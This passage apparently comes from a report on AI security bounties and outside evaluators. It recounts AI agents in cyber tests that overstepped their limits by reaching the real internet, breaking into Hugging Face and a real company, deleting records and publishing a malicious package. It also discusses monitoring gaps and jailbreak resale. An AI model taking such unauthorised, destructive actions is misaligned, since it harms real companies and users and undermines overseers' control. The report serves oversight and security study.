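| 19 July | A monitoring tool noticed more unusual activity | Staff investigated and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The connection emerged when OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with a break-in to its systems, and OpenAI's server name had appeared in its investigation. The discovery thus depended on the victim's security staff as well as OpenAI's monitoring.

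Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert, two weeks before the break-in. More outside testers would not have solved that problem, because OpenAI's tool had worked and its staff had decided the test could go on. General security monitoring also uncovered UK AISI's unsanctioned runs that month.

Anthropic found its cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January.

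Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude identified the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. The original search had found three cases, the wider one found four, and three were in both, so treating the searches as separate teams gives an estimated total of (3 × 4) ÷ 3 = 4. This is weak evidence that no cases were missed, because the searches were far from independent. Both relied on AI, and Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it began the second.

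The same outside partner had built all four tests. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, 15 real systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published.

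A developer's first account of an incident may be honest but wrong about the cause. Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

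### Why a product bounty could not reach them

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so outside bounty hunters could not test it. OpenAI does sell versions of GPT-5.6, the other model involved, but the agents in the July tests ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's models also ran without the cyber safeguards included in its products.

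Those safeguards would probably have hidden the behaviour from a bounty hunter. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber classifiers on the three main cases and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. A hunter who tried something similar on the public product would have learned that the block worked, but very little about what the model would do without it.

When Anthropic recreated the scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, which would easily have met OpenAI's threshold for prompt injections. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. But outsiders lacked the unprotected model and the faulty test environment. They would also have needed a lot of computing time, since each original run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

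Ordinary security bounties might have removed some of the steps in the Hugging Face attack. The agents used unknown flaws in a commercial software package and in Hugging Face's systems, along with credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. An outsider could have found and reported any of these first. But fixing a few more flaws might only have delayed the agents. OpenAI closed one route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back online through another by 8 July.

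Catching this kind of failure earlier takes people who can see a developer's internal tests and alerts. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fall outside that period. Redwood Research also says that OpenAI redacted information the investigators thought important, and that the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. However, after the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, which METR says greatly strengthened their work.

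On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement that gives METR staff employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six of them have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

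Evaluators with this access could ask why staff had let a test continue after an alert, a question no bounty hunter would know to ask. But six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they will have to rely on automated searches, and the first of Anthropic's searches missed a case.

### Objections to paying outsiders

Critics complain that bounties let rich companies get skilled work cheaply. OpenAI paid Parameter $5,000 for the flaw that exposed private chats. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called that payment "a bit cheap" for something so serious. OpenAI's new rates support his view, since it now pays up to about ten times as much for a one-click account takeover if every bonus applies.

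Parameter may still receive more money, because its award falls within the 30 days for which OpenAI promised to pay the difference. If OpenAI rates the flaw as critical, Parameter could get up to $25,000 more before bonuses.

A security firm gains from publishing what it finds, because the write-up advertises its skills to customers. People who depend on bounties for income have more reason to complain, because they bear the cost of every search that finds nothing. This is partly why bounties compare so well with hiring staff. Higher rewards help only those who succeed, whereas grants or fixed fees would also pay for failed attempts, which give developers evidence they need.

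Another objection is that bounties are mainly publicity. A large maximum reward, such as OpenAI's $172,000, can attract press coverage even if the company never pays it. Developers also cite outside testing when someone challenges their safeguards, as Anthropic did after the report of a narrow bypass in Fable 5. Still, a company that pays for reports of 409 security flaws gets more than publicity if it fixes them. The objection is harder to answer when a company announces prizes but no results, as OpenAI did with its biology bounties.

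Bounties also favour flaws that are easy to demonstrate, and OpenAI's bonus for high-quality reports strengthens this bias. But curl and Google were already receiving more invalid reports than their staff could handle, and relaxing the standard of proof for everything would make that problem worse. It would be better to relax it only for the gravest harms, for which a single success would be enough under the forum post's proposal, and to fund slower research separately.

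Criminals and exploit dealers can offer more for a flaw than the developer. In 2019, Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and resold them mainly to governments, advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Meta's highest bounty is $300,000. A company could not match every such offer, and if it tried, its own security staff might be tempted to resign and hunt for bugs instead.

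Most bug hunters have reasons to accept a bounty smaller than what a criminal would pay. A bounty is legal, comes from a known buyer and may lead to public credit or a job. Bounties also put a criminal's purchase at risk, because a flaw loses much of its value once someone else reports it. Anyone who had bought the ChatGPT flaw in early October would have been unable to use it against the web versions by the 26th.

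A bounty offers less protection when the flaw is a jailbreak. A dishonest finder can claim the reward and also sell the method to several buyers, and the developer can't tell whether anyone else has it. A higher reward doesn't solve this, so the developer has to fix the flaw quickly and warn competitors whose models may share it.
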